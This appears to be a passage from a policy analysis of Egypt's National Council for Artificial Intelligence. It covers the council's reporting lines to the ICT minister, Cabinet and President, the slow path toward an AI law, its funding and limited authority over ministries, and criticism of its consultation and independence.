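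Kilani, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Sadat City, mostly paraphrases the decree, but he cites it by article and links to a copy on Google Drive. He also cites its publication in issue 47 bis of the Official Gazette, dated 24 November 2019, three days after the Cabinet meeting. His account matches the Cabinet's announcement and is better evidence than a database entry or one sentence in a lawyers' guide. The Cabinet's January 2026 changes could have altered the reporting line, though no report mentions this.

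It is easy to see why others place the council under the ministry, because the decree lets the ICT minister run it. According to Kilani, the minister, as chair:

- chooses three experts to sit on the council
- forms the technical secretariat from among the members and defines its duties
- heads the executive office, or delegates someone to do so

The executive office has eight other members, drawn from the council, who follow up the council's practical work. So the council formally belongs to the Cabinet, but the minister controls most of its daily work. Having the council report only to the ministry would make little sense, since the minister would both submit and receive the reports.

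### Links with the Cabinet and the President

The council can reach the prime minister through its six-monthly report and through the minister who chairs it. The minister can bring a proposal to the Cabinet, which can turn it into a decision that applies to the whole government.

In November 2026 the Cabinet approved a draft decision to create a "comprehensive national data system" covering all ministries, governorates and government bodies, according to Vetogate's *الحكومة تتحرك لتعزيز استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي وتؤكد* (2026). The system will use AI tools and include a platform for economic forecasts. The article does not mention who proposed it. The council may have, since it had complained about poorly integrated public databases since 2021, but the ministry or another part of government could equally have suggested it.

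None of the six-monthly reports required by Article 5 seems to be public. If the council has followed the article since 2019, it has sent more than a dozen to the prime minister and the President. The progress report that the council adopted in September 2026 covered January to June, so it may be one of these reports, although Al-Dostor did not report that it went to either office.

The Cabinet approved the council's creation and later its wider remit. The President's role is less formal but still important. In his opening statement to the National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), El-Sisi wrote that he had "mandated" the council to develop a comprehensive national plan. The Cabinet had already given it that task in 2019, but the two accounts can both be true because the President and the government set public policy together. El-Sisi also announced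 the second strategy himself in January 2025, according to Middle East AI News.

More recently, the President gave the council assignments on government bodies' use of generative AI. The council discussed them in September 2026, but Al-Dostor's report includes neither their date nor their text, so it is unclear whether the President asked for particular rules or just for progress on the subject.

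The President has another link to the council through its members. Kilani lists among them representatives of the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency, and notes that both bodies answer directly to the President. He could therefore hear about the council's work without waiting for a report from the prime minister.

### From the governance framework to an AI law

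Parliament has no role in the council under the decree as Kilani describes it, but only parliament can turn the council's policies into law. For example, the government hopes that trying out the National AI Governance Framework of March 2026 first will help it write an AI law that reflects how the market works in practice, according to Middle East AI News.

| Step | Who takes it | Position in late November 2026 |
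|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | The council | Done in March 2026 |
| Apply it and learn from the results | ICT ministry, a technical checking body, sector regulators | No public results |
| Draft a government AI bill | Government; lead ministry not named | Draft reported in August 2025 |
| Approve the bill and send it to the House | Cabinet | No report of this |
| Study the bill and vote on it | House of Representatives | Reports only of members' own bills |
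| Accept the bill or object to it | President | Not reached |
| Write the detailed rules | Probably the ICT ministry | Not reached |

AFTE cites an August 2025 news report in which the head of the House communications committee announced that the government had prepared a new AI bill. That was seven months before the council published the framework that is supposed to inform the law. The government may have put the draft aside to gain experience first, or it may be revising the draft while the ministry applies the framework. AFTE wrote in July 2026 that the government was still drafting, but its only source was the 2025 report.

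Members of parliament have proposed their own AI legislation without waiting for the government. Amira Saber proposed an AI governance bill with 24 articles in 2024. In November 2026, Bassam El-Sawaf of the Egyptian Social Democratic Party submitted a bill on digital education and the uses of AI, according to Al-Ahaly's *مشروع قانون أمام البرلمان بشأن تنظيم التعليم الرقمي واستخدامات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The next day, another member, Osama Madkour, called for faster passage of a comprehensive law on AI in government administration, which suggests that Egypt did not yet have one, as Shorouk reported in *النائب أسامة مدكور يطالب بالإسراع في إصدار تشريع متكامل* (2026).

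A law on data may come first. On 3 November 2026, Ahmed Badawy, who chairs the House communications committee, announced that the government would submit a bill within weeks on classifying data and sharing it between executive bodies (Vetogate, *رئيس اتصالات النواب*, 2026). The council "activated" its open data policy in March 2026, but according to AFTE, the policy cannot have much effect until parliament acts, because it rules out releasing data until Egypt has a data governance law and rules to implement it. The bill Badawy described is about sharing data inside government, so it may not be enough to allow public release.

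An AI law that left the detailed rules to the ICT ministry could face long delays after it passed. Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Law in 2020 and gave the ministry six months to complete the detailed rules. According to AFTE, the ministry issued them on 1 November 2025, about five years after the law.

The Senate, Egypt's advisory upper chamber, has also discussed AI. In June 2026, an ICT ministry representative spoke to its defence and national security committee about AI security, according to Moawad (2026), in *MCIT*. In November, the Senate spent two days debating a study of AI as a tool for managing the economy and public finances. The ministers of communications, industry, investment and finance took part, and on 24 November the Senate's president referred the report to El-Sisi. Vetogate's article on the debate does not mention the council. Parliament seems to deal with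 AI mainly through ministers, which is unsurprising because the council's chair is one of them.

### The ICT ministry's money, staff and products

The council has no published budget of its own. The OECD's database entry lists the council's spending as "Don't know" and records no private funding. Egyptian officials told the OECD for its 2024 review that the government had budgeted for the national AI strategy since 2020, and that most of the money went to the ICT ministry. The OECD asked for more openness about how the government divided the money between projects and how others could apply for funding.

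It is unknown how much of this money goes to the council, but a council that mainly meets and publishes documents should cost little compared with the projects it oversees. There is no public staff figure either. Kilani assumes, from his reading of the decree, that the secretariat has a director general and a group of employees. Since ministry employees gave editorial support to the first strategy, the council probably borrows much of its staff from the ministry.

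The ministry also builds AI systems through its Applied Innovation Center, which the OECD described as the main body carrying out the first strategy. The centre works on healthcare, urban and agricultural planning, and Arabic language tools. It built Lughat, an app for learning English, as well as Karnak and Bel-Masry, which featured at the council's September 2026 meeting. The OECD thought such work would be hard to expand without a clear funding mechanism.

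There is a good case for concentrating the work in one place, because AI engineers are scarce in Egypt and many leave for jobs abroad. A single centre can serve ministries that would struggle to hire their own. The OECD also praised the ICT ministry for bringing other ministries and outside groups together to design the first strategy. That praise deserves some weight, but the ministry supported the review, and designing a strategy is easier than getting other ministries to pay for it.

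### How far the council can hold other ministries to its plans

The same Egyptian officials told the OECD that there was no clear mandate on how other ministries should contribute to AI projects, which is the most serious weakness in the arrangement.

The decree gives the council little power over ministries and other state bodies. According to Kilani, the council coordinates with them, which is much weaker than instructing them. It has one month to give its opinion on AI agreements that state bodies conclude, but Kilani complains that the decree sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The decree exempts agreements related to the work of security and oversight bodies, probably to protect secrets, so the council may know little about some of the state's most sensitive uses of AI.

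The original membership did not help. Besides the chair and the three experts, Kilani lists seven seats:

- the ministries of defence, interior, foreign affairs, higher education and planning
- the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority

This is much stronger evidence of who joined in 2019 than the OECD's list of interviewees, and it confirms several seats that official summaries leave uncertain. The ministries of health and agriculture are missing, although both fields were priorities in the first strategy. Unless they joined later, the council was planning work for ministries that had no seat, and it would have needed their goodwill or an order from the prime minister to get that work done.

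Some ministers may also prefer other bodies. According to a Vetogate headline from around the time of the Senate debate, the industry minister called on the government to activate the National Council for Industrial Production to unify AI applications. He may have meant only factory systems, but coordinating AI across the economy is the sort of work the AI council was supposed to do.

Monitoring has improved since the OECD's review, which recommended targets, monitoring plans and timelines for interim results. The council now has targets for 2030, a half-yearly progress report and 56 sub-indicators, whose approval Cairo Governorate's official portal reported in March 2026. These should make it easier to notice when a ministry falls behind. The council's main remedy is still to report the problem to the prime minister and the President. There is no sign of a separate public budget or a new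 mandate for the other ministries.

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranked Egypt 51st of 195 countries, up 14 places from a year earlier, and gave it full marks for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News. This supports the view that the council and the ministry are good at producing policy. The OECD worried mainly about the money and duties needed to carry out that policy.

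### Consultation and independence

AFTE criticised the Egyptian Centre for Artificial Intelligence for leaving parliament and civil society out of its consultations. It found that the centre had consulted widely, but only with technology companies, technical experts, government institutions, and regional and international initiatives. Unlike the first strategy, the second does not name the experts behind it. The council's charter for responsible AI provides for a review every two years with expert input, so the first was due in 2025. AFTE found no information on the consultations or who took part.

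AFTE based its finding about consultations on the centre's public list of events, which would not include private meetings. Still, the OECD had made a similar point two years earlier, when it recommended working more with civil society, consulting citizens and including underrepresented groups. The two organisations have different aims, so their agreement makes the criticism more convincing.

The government responds that it already works with outsiders. El-Sisi's statement in the first strategy presents partnership between the government and private companies as the model for the whole plan, and the OECD confirmed that business, academia and technical specialists took part. After AFTE's study came out, the Senate's debate in November 2026 brought parliament further into the discussion, though the senators were debating their own study, not a draft from the council.

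Neither AFTE nor the OECD directly assessed whether the council is independent of the ICT ministry. Judging by the decree, it isn't. The same minister promotes the AI industry, oversees a centre that builds AI products and chairs the council that judges the results. In its governance framework, the government defends this mix of roles as "State as Orchestrator", the idea that the state should supply infrastructure, data and training while also setting safeguards for high-risk systems. This is reasonable for a young industry that needs public help, and one minister can make sure that support and safeguards fit together.

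This is less reassuring when the state itself uses AI. AFTE points out that the second strategy includes using AI to assess court cases and gauge public opinion. It fears these tools could undermine fair trials and increase surveillance. The charter requires a human to take responsibility for final decisions, but AFTE worries that this could become a formality. The council would be better able to challenge such uses if some members came from outside the government and did not owe their seats to the minister.
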